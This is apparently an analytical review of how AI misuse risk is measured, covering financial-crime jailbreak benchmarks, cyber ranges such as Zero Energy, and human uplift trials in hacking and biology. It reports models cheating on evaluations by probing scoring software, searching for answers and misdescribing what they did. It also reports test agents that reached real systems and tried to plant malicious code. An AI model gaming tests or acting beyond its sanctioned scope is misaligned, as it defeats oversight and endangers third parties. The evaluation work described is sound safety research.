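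The high rates reported by Dimino and colleagues should be interpreted with some care. The models tested had at most 72 billion parameters, and background instructions encouraged frank answers about how financial crimes work. The rise over five rounds also partly reflects the counting method. The attacking model retried only the requests that had failed, and earlier successes stayed in the total, so the rate could not fall. The size of the rise is still informative because it differed between models. Nemotron-3-Nano went from 53% to 96%, while a Qwen model that started at 59% reached only 80%.

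Dimino and colleagues argue that counting successes treats a vague hint and a working plan alike, so they also score each reply for severity:

*score = ½A − ½H × S × (1 − 0.2D) − 0.1E*

A is the share of judges who said the model declined but offered safe information, and H is the share who said it gave harmful help. S is the severity of that help, from one-third to 1. D is the share who noticed a legal or ethical disclaimer, and E measures how much the judges disagreed, from 0 to 1. The final score is the average over all requests, and every model scored below zero.

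A severe failure that all three judges recognise scores −0.5. Adding a disclaimer raises the score to −0.4, although a disclaimer would presumably not deter a money launderer. A plain refusal scores zero. A model that gave dangerous help on half of all requests and safe guidance on the other half would also average zero, so a bank choosing between it and a model that refused everything would want to see the failures reported separately.

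Neither study shows that the advice would work. Cheng and colleagues tell their judge, GPT-4.1, to consider whether a reply could be carried out in the real world, but it has only the text to go on. Dimino and colleagues don't report results for each crime separately. They also make no comparison with a search engine, so their figures measure compliance rather than uplift. They conclude that models reject openly harmful requests fairly well but struggle when a request sounds professional. Some of their examples, such as aggressive tax minimisation, are close to work that accountants do legally.

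The results from *FinVault* are firmer because they rest on changed records. They also show how an average can mislead. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave way to a smaller share of attacks than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (6.7% against 7.4%), but at least one of Yang and colleagues' eight techniques could exploit a larger share of Haiku's weaknesses (26% against 21%). A patient attacker would care more about the second comparison. In the anti-money-laundering and compliance settings, attack success ranged from 11.5% to 52.1%. However, the agents in these tests belong to the firm under attack, so the results provide little evidence about whether a chatbot would help a launderer who has no access to such an agent.

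*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) bases its financial tasks on American rules on fraud, money laundering and spoofing (placing orders with the intention of cancelling them). *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) scores how far a model's compliance with harmful instructions escalates during a conversation, which distinguishes a model that complies once from one that continues to comply.

### Why success is hard to score

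A scam succeeds when the victim pays, but laundering succeeds only if the money gets through without the bank noticing, and it may take months to find out whether it did. A tester could build a simulated bank, but its alarms would be only as good as the tester's guess about real ones, which banks have good reason to keep secret. A plan that got past the simulation might therefore fail at a real bank, or the reverse.

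Market manipulation depends on how other traders react. *AI Trading* (2026) warns that models could write misleading commentary for a pump-and-dump scheme, in which someone talks up an asset and then sells it, but it doesn't measure this risk. Testing the commentary on a real market would be a crime, and in a simulated market the price change would depend on how readily the designer had made the simulated traders believe rumours.

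The same purchase can be legal or insider dealing, depending on what the buyer knew. A tester can include that knowledge in the request and see whether the model refuses. A chatbot probably adds little to the trade itself, because the advantage comes from inside information, which the chatbot doesn't have. Help with hiding the trade might matter more.

Organised launderers, too, are already capable without a chatbot. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* cites estimates that more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency passed through scam-linked accounts in four years, and the scam compounds have their own laundering specialists. A chatbot that explains the basics would add nothing for them, but it might help a small-time fraudster who can't afford a specialist. The scores in these benchmarks don't distinguish between these two kinds of user.

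The most convincing test would probably take place inside a bank. Volunteers, some with a model and some without, would each design a pattern of invented transactions. The bank would run each pattern through a copy of its own monitoring system and count the alerts. This would give a success rate, a baseline and a cost. The bank could hardly publish the details, though, because a list of the patterns that got through would help launderers.

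## Cyber attack: from single exercises to simulated networks

Hacking is easier to score than money laundering, because testers can build the target and check automatically whether the model got in. The main weakness of cyber tests is that models keep becoming too capable for them. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* noted that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. By December, two models had broken into the hardest simulated network the institute had built.

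### Four kinds of test

Testers use four main kinds of cyber test, which run from the least to the most like a real attack:

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as success | Main skill tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | A written question | An answer that matches the key | Recall and understanding |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | A small target system and hacking tools | Retrieving a hidden string | One or two techniques |
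| Exploit tests | Real software, sometimes with a flaw already identified | A working exploit or another set objective | Finding flaws and turning them into attacks |
| Cyber ranges | A starting point in a simulated network and a goal | Reaching the goal, with credit for steps on the way | Planning and combining many techniques |

**Knowledge questions** are quick and inexpensive to run. AISI has described putting hundreds of them to a model and scoring the answers automatically. But a model that can explain how an attack works may be unable to carry it out. The test also stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, because the remaining errors may be in the answer key. If ten of the key's 200 answers were wrong, a model with perfect knowledge would score 95%.

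**Capture-the-flag tasks** require the model to act. AISI grades its tasks at four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. Scores near the maximum also depend on how testers count successes. Irregular, an outside testing company, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once. Counting this way makes sense if an attacker can keep trying, but it shows little about how reliably the model succeeds.

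In **exploit tests**, a model must turn a flaw in real software into a working attack, called an exploit. One benchmark, ExploitBench, gives the model the flaw and requires a complete exploit. In July 2026, the British and American institutes used it in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* and found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, trailed the leading closed American models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, got a perfect score, as Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The benchmark therefore can't distinguish Astra from a stronger model, and it doesn't test whether a model can find the flaw itself.

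Irregular's FrontierCyber does test that, on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, so the test can still measure further improvement. The difficulty labels seem to be a poor guide to model performance, though, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

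**Cyber ranges** test whether a model can combine separate tasks into a full attack. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that tests of separate tasks underestimate the risk. Its example suggests the opposite, because a model that passes every task but can't combine them would look more dangerous in those tests than it is.

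Ranges are much harder than single exercises because a model has to complete many steps in a row. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model gets one try at each. With a 90% chance of success at each step, it would finish the whole attack only about 3% of the time. At 96.3% it would finish 30% of the time, and at 98.4%, 60%. Real models can retry failed steps, and some steps are much harder than others, but a small gain in reliability can still turn a model that almost never finishes into one that usually does. On Irregular's own scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

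### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a small corporate network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the objective as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database, with the steps grouped into nine milestones. The model repeatedly chooses an action, runs it with ordinary security tools and reads the result. Testers can learn something even from failed attempts, because they can see how far each one got.

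In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. The three complete attempts account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. It finished six attempts out of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three out of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* These samples are so small that three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than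 a third of the time.

Better evidence of improvement comes from "Cooling Tower", a range that includes the kind of technology used to run industrial equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete it. That version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure showed little about attacks on industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint completed the range in three of ten attempts. AISI also noted that the improvement came without a new release. A developer that tests one checkpoint and ships a later one could therefore be relying on an out-of-date result.

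Results also depend on the computing budget. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit. A criminal with more money or patience might get further.

### Measuring tasks in human hours

Two ranges are too few to show a trend, so AISI also tracks progress with a larger set of self-contained hacking tasks. It measures each task's length by how long a human expert would take to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Models tend to fail more often on longer tasks, so testers can estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which they call the model's time horizon.

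On tasks like AISI's that take an expert about 16 minutes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed about four times in five, using no more than 2.5 million tokens. The 16 minutes is the expert's working time, not the model's, and it doesn't imply that the model could do everything an expert does in that time.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the leading models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. A 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes in a year at the slower pace and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend or a single jump.

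The exact figures are uncertain. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has few human timings for any of them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time it tried. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth whenever the testers removed the token limit. If a model passes every long task, its horizon is too long for these tasks to measure, and AISI says it can't calculate horizons at all without the token limit.

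The token limit keeps results comparable over time, but it may distort the trend, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. In a later post, AISI reported that raising the limits changes how fast frontier models appear to improve.

The overall direction is better established. AISI's 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. METR's measurements of software tasks give a doubling time of 4.2 months over a similar period. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The rough agreement is reassuring because Lyptus used a 50% success rate and different tasks.

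### Zero Energy

A network without defences was becoming too easy, so AISI built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results from the hardest of these networks so far. Zero Energy represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has fairly strong security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a route open.

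AISI built the test with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The work took five months. The model starts on a machine with access to the network but no login details, and has to gain administrative control of the research section. The reviewers found no complete route to that target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relied on another outlet's summary. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

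| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The five hours reported in headlines was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. A model with a true success rate of about 74% could also succeed in 12 out of 12 runs, but even that rate is far above the older model's rate of zero.

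AISI was particularly struck that the models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges. This fits the lack of a planted route, which meant a model couldn't succeed just by recognising a standard exercise.

However, an error in a router's set-up made the test easier by letting the models reach internal systems directly, when they should have had to break into the outer computers first. The results therefore show what the models could do from inside a network, not that they could have got in from the internet. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version. AISI had also switched off a Windows security feature that didn't work properly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.

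The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable in one respect, because larger budgets and better tools would probably improve the results. But fixing the router error and adding the missing protection could make Zero Energy harder for the same models.

### What the simulated networks leave out

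The most important omission is people defending the network. In The Last Ones, a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no security team to investigate a warning or disconnect a machine. If each of 32 steps had a 5% chance of being noticed, even a model that never failed a step would have only a 19% chance of completing them all unnoticed.

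A typical run takes 15 hours, which would give a security team that checked every alert within an hour plenty of time to intervene, but not one that was away for the weekend. The tests can't show how a model would respond to defenders who intervened, or how much slower it would be if it had to stay hidden. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC, who said the Zero Energy results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders.

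The tests probably understate the danger because they give the model a single network to attack, while a criminal can try thousands of organisations and needs to break into only the weakest. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. He also noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks. But real networks are bigger and less tidy, and most depend on cloud services that the simulation doesn't have.

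The attacker's costs are also mostly missing. The cost-per-success formula for scam calls works here too. If an attempt cost $168 and succeeded against one company in 50, each success would cost $8,400. That would be cheap for a gang demanding a $200,000 ransom, but not for someone hoping to steal a few hundred dollars. The cost is also falling quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was 61% lower than that of GPT-6 Astra, which appeared about ten weeks earlier.

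However, the $168 covers only the model's computing costs. AISI ran these models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. A criminal would have to get past the safeguards and the developer's monitoring, find a way into the network, and then turn that access into money. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

### The case that defenders gain too

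A company can run the same model against its own network, using information that an outsider lacks, and fix the flaws it finds before a criminal can exploit them. A software maker that fixes a flaw protects every customer who installs the update. Defenders told AISI that recent models had brought significant advances in finding vulnerabilities. AISI's engineers have used frontier models to look for mistakes in the set-up of their research platform.

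To give defenders a head start, Anthropic launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software when it announced Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the model's cyber capabilities, and pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. But the similar results may only mean that both models were very capable.

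OpenAI offered vetted defenders a less restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates. Such refusals can reduce the defenders' advantage.

The main objection is that an attacker can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while a defender has to fix it without breaking anything and then get everyone to install the fix. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch exposed systems within hours, not days, and to replace or disconnect old systems they can't patch. This is sound advice, but a small firm with no security staff may not be able to follow it.

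How much defenders gain therefore depends heavily on what they do before criminals get similar models. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed like closed ones from 4 to 7 months earlier; the gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. If a company found 100 flaws and fixed 90 before then, it would be much safer, but an attacker might need only one of the other ten. Large companies with good security teams may well end up more secure, while hospitals and small businesses that run old equipment seem more likely to end up less secure.

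### Cheating and broken tests

A model can sometimes get the hidden string without doing the hacking. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Some models searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked systems that weren't the target or probed the scoring software for the answer.

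AISI looked for such cheating attempts in 475 runs by each of five models and found them in all five. The rates, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The gap between the highest and lowest is probably real, but the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less.

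Another language model did the first check by reading the full record of each run. It may have missed some cases, so the rates are lower limits, and they include all attempts at cheating, whether or not they succeeded. AISI staff review the records of its published capability tests by hand, and to the best of the institute's knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results.

If a model solves 60% of tasks properly and cheats on another 10% by looking up the answers, its score of 70% overstates its skill. But a model that cheats by breaking into the scoring system has shown some hacking ability, even if the task was meant to measure a different one, and a criminal wouldn't follow the rules. Testers therefore need to exclude cheating from the score but still report it.

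Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. The models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

Other testers have had the same problem. CAISI searched its old records and found cases where models had come across solutions or exploited the scoring. Human reviewers then confirmed these cases. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

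Testers may not have time for careful review. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) quoted an estimate that outside evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before launch and now sometimes get as little as five days. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy between 10 and 13 November, shortly before its release. Twelve runs of about 15 hours each would produce roughly 180 hours of activity to check.

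Testers' mistakes can also make results misleading. A configuration error made one of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks impossible, and a model working on it was so persistent that it tried to reach AISI's own testing systems from an outside service, though it did no damage. Failing an impossible task shows nothing about a model's ability, and Zero Energy's faulty router made success easier than it should have been.

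### When test agents reached real systems

In 2026, some agents went beyond the simulated targets. During a test in July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and Anthropic also reported incidents. Later that month, agents in one of AISI's tests acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

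The testers had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. The runs also weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but agents in other runs misbehaved with correct instructions. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company and the institute had different expectations of how tests with internet access would run (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

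AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI had resumed most of its work by 1 October, after tightening control of internet access, starting to monitor tests as they run, and changing how it designs them. Models used to get internet access by default, but testers must now justify it. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. This is much safer, but a real attacker could look things up and download tools, so a model that fails an offline test might still succeed in a real attack.

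## Trials with human participants, and the re-test with agents

Zero Energy and the other cyber ranges let a model work alone, so they don't measure how much a chatbot would help a person doing the hacking. AISI commissioned RAND to measure this in a trial with human participants. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) reported little clear uplift from the chatbots of 2025. Four weeks later, RAND reported that newer models, working as agents, had solved every challenge in the trial.

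### RAND's trial of 157 people

The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical users, some with a background in cybersecurity. They had eight hours to attempt challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. RAND randomly gave half of them access to AI tools, and the rest worked without AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

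This was a large trial for the field. Gupta and colleagues compared earlier weapons-related studies, including trials with 30, 10 and 8 participants.

The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Aguirre and colleagues report that the estimates of uplift in chain completion were generally not statistically significant.

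An 18-point gain, if real, would easily exceed the 10-point minimum in Amazon's rule for material uplift, although that rule also requires statistical significance. But a trial of this size could easily miss such a gain. Suppose 10% of people finish without AI and 28% finish with it. A trial with 78 people in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting a significant difference. If only half of them were novices, the chance of detecting one among the novices would be only slightly above 50%.

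The 13-point gap between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the errors in two estimates. It could also be partly due to the choice of chain. If most technical participants could finish the easiest chain unaided, AI could not have improved their results much.

On the harder chains, by contrast, nearly everyone in both groups failed. A trial with that result can rule out a large uplift in completing the task, but it can't show whether the AI group came closer to finishing.

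The scores on individual questions are therefore more informative. Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, an effect Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave participants some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. In real crime, such help might increase how many people attempt an attack and how long they persist more than it increases their chance of success. The researchers advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

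AI may also have saved time. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't statistically significant either. They also leave out everyone who failed, which can distort the comparison. Suppose four quick novices finish in two hours without AI. With AI, those four finish in one hour, and eight slower novices who would otherwise have failed finish in four. The average time among finishers rises from two hours to three, even though AI helped all twelve. The real saving in RAND's trial could therefore be larger than measured, or there could be none.

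Half of the participants with AI access had a request refused at least once. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-up messages, which would be roughly 16 people. The trial therefore measured what people could get from models with safeguards, which is the right test for an ordinary customer. The results may understate the help available to someone with an uncensored model or a reliable jailbreak.

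### The same challenges, with an agent

For the re-test, RAND used Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model write and run programs on a computer. With two publicly available models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour. The computing cost less than $20 in total. The researchers gave simple instructions that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and stepped in only to deal with stalled processes.

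A novice using a chatbot has to understand its advice, enter the right commands, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough to get a useful answer. The person may fail at any of these steps even if the model is capable of completing the attack. An agent does this work itself, so the attack no longer depends on the person's skill. The person still has to choose a target, pay for the computing and be willing to commit the crime.

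Spending more on tokens can also partly replace skill. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two cyber ranges. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill. The Decoder reports a similar effect in the Lyptus tests. With a 50% success rate, GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours when given two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when given ten million.

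Real offenders show some sign of the same change. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity and found that the least skilled users used about 16 attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026).

For the re-test, RAND recruited no new participants and assigned nobody at random, so it has no uplift figure to compare with the trial's 18 points. The re-test also used newer models that could act on their own, and researchers rather than volunteers operated them, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much each change contributed. To separate the effects, RAND could give one group of novices the newer models as chatbots and another group the same models in Claude Code. It could also run the 2025 models as agents.

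RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This seems a fair inference because the researchers contributed so little, but they knew that the challenges could be solved and could recognise when a process had stalled. A novice might give up at that point. RAND acknowledges that some non-technical people would find installing the software daunting, but adds that a chatbot can help with that too.

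These challenges are weaker evidence about real attacks, because the target systems had known weaknesses and nobody was defending them. RAND thinks it reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. That is plausible for a neglected server with a published flaw, but much less so for a company whose staff would notice the intrusion. RAND wants tests with active defenders, but these would cost more to build, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill. RAND also notes that its tests leave out any help AI gives defenders.

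One model saved time and money by using progress that another model had made on the same system. RAND treats this as a warning about real networks, where an agent might exploit what an earlier intruder left behind. It is also a flaw in the test, because the second model didn't have to do all the work. Testers can avoid this by restoring the target to its original state before each run.

### Whether beginners gain more than experts

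RAND's figures suggest that AI helps weaker participants more than stronger ones. *Decompiling the Synergy*, a study by Basque, Doria and colleagues presented in February 2026, found firmer evidence of this for reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. Attackers use this skill to find flaws to exploit, and defenders use it to find flaws to fix or to study malware. The study recruited 24 novices and 24 experts in reverse engineering.

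Each participant attempted two challenges of similar difficulty and could use a language model on only one, chosen at random. Participants then explained in writing how someone could retrieve a hidden string from the program. Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8 and agreed on 98% of the individual points. The main measure was the score divided by the minutes spent.

With the model, novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute. Using unrounded figures, the researchers calculate a gain of about 98%. The experts' rate did not change significantly. The size of the novices' gain is somewhat uncertain, because another passage in the study gives their average without the model as 0.06. That figure may cover both challenges, but if it is the correct baseline, the gain is only about 17%.

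Basque and colleagues found no significant difference between novices with the model and the experts, and concluded that the novices had matched them. But with 24 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Participants also classified themselves as novices or experts, and the novices reported an average of two years' experience, so they were far from complete beginners.

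The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes hindered participants. Three participants reported a flaw that didn't exist because the model had suggested it, and they spent more than three times as long as average on that code. People who more often asked the model to look for flaws tended to understand the program less well. The answers may have misled them, or people who were already lost may have asked more often.

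The model seemed to help most at the start. Nine of its ten best-performing users asked all their questions about a piece of code the first time they looked at it. This fits RAND's finding about early questions, although people who quickly understood the code may have had no reason to ask again.

Hacking competitions provide far more data, but it is harder to interpret. Hack The Box, which sells cybersecurity training, ran a three-day competition with 36 challenges in November 2025. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

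Hack The Box calls this a controlled comparison, but teams registered as either using AI agents or not, and the company describes no random assignment. A team that can connect an AI agent to a competition probably has more technical skill and enthusiasm than the average entrant. Some of the 27-point gap may therefore be due to differences between the teams rather than to the agents.

The company calculated its headline figure, that AI teams had a solve rate 3.2 times as high as human-only teams, by averaging the ratios for each challenge. Under this method, a challenge that 1% of AI teams and 0.1% of human-only teams solved would count as a tenfold advantage, even though almost every team failed it. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and human-only teams 16%, a ratio of 1.7. Including the teams that solved nothing would make the rates roughly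 20% and 7%, a ratio of about 2.7.

The advantage fell to 1.69 among the top 5% of teams, and the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges while the best AI team solved 32. This fits the idea that AI helps weaker competitors more. But the top 5% of 120 teams is only six, so one or two unusually good teams could change the figure considerably.

Published accounts of the AI teams' speed conflict. Hack The Box says AI teams were 43% faster among all teams that solved challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as slightly slower on average. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. All three say the best AI teams were much faster than their human counterparts,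 but the overall speed figure can't be relied on until the company explains the discrepancy.

Some studies of novices who use agents have very few participants. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice for almost a year and compared that person's results on five challenges with those of 29 entrants in the previous year's contest. Such a study can record in detail how someone learns to work with an agent, but with one participant it can't separate the effect of the agent from that person's talent or persistence.

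### Written tasks and laboratory work

Two biology trials published in 2026 show that results can depend heavily on the task participants are given. Both trials gave novices access to leading models from mid-2025.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices written questions and computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with LLMs also outscored experts on three of the four question sets with expert results, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

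*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Four of the 77 participants with access to language models completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

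The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without models and 40% with them. RAND's harder chains had the same problem. In both cases, a larger pilot study might have shown that the tasks were too difficult.

Hong's team took unusual care over the baseline. They blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on the internet group's devices and network, which dealt with the main weakness that *STREAM (ChemBio)* identifies in such trials. Only four of the 76 people in that group later reported using AI for the study, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

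As in RAND's trial, measuring partial progress gave a more detailed picture. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models reached each of 21 of them, even though few people in either group finished. In both trials, AI seems to have helped people begin a difficult task more clearly than it helped them complete it.

The laboratory participants needed manual skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A model's success on written questions is therefore weak evidence that a beginner could do the physical work.

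Hacking doesn't have that protection, because a computer can carry out the whole attack. Like the laboratory volunteers, RAND's participants had to act on a chatbot's advice themselves, and most failed on the harder chains. An agent can take those actions itself. Zhang and colleagues found an early sign of this on computer-based tasks, where models working alone often did better than novices using them. Testing only people who use chatbots would have missed the more serious risk.

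### When the models change faster than the trial

Human trials are slow, and the models change while researchers recruit people, get ethical approval, give participants time to work, and analyse and review the results.

| Trial | When people took part | Some of the newest models used | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | September 2025 to January 2026 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | May 2026 |
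| Hong and colleagues | June to August 2025 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | February 2026 |
| Basque and colleagues | 2024 to 2025 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | February 2026 |

GPT-5 was almost ten months old when the RAND trial appeared. Lyptus estimates that the length of hacking task leading models can complete doubles every 5.7 months, which would mean it more than tripled in that time. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months would mean it quadrupled. Such trends may not continue smoothly, but the re-test suggests this one was not misleading. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 are no longer the leading models either.

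The May report accurately found that novices couldn't carry out the harder attacks even with the chatbots of August 2025. By April 2026, that finding was a poor guide to what someone could do with a publicly available agent.

Researchers could keep up by adding new models while a trial is running. Hong and colleagues gave participants GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as they came out, in the last few weeks of the study. This is realistic, since a criminal would also switch to a better model, but it makes the result an average over several models. If the last one were much more helpful than the others, the average would not show it. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 partway through their study and found no significant effect on their results, but only 11% of participants used it.

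A shorter trial would reduce the delay, but it would also change what the trial measures and would still take time to set up. Outside testers sometimes get only days with a model before its release, which is hardly enough time to recruit 157 people and analyse their results.

RAND's pair of studies suggests a more practical arrangement, in which researchers run a careful trial with human participants once, keep the challenges private, and give the same challenges to each new model as an agent. The results from participants without AI should stay useful for longer than those from participants with it, because unaided performance doesn't depend on which model is newest. Each re-test on RAND's challenges costs less than $20 in computing, so a developer could run one within days of training a model.

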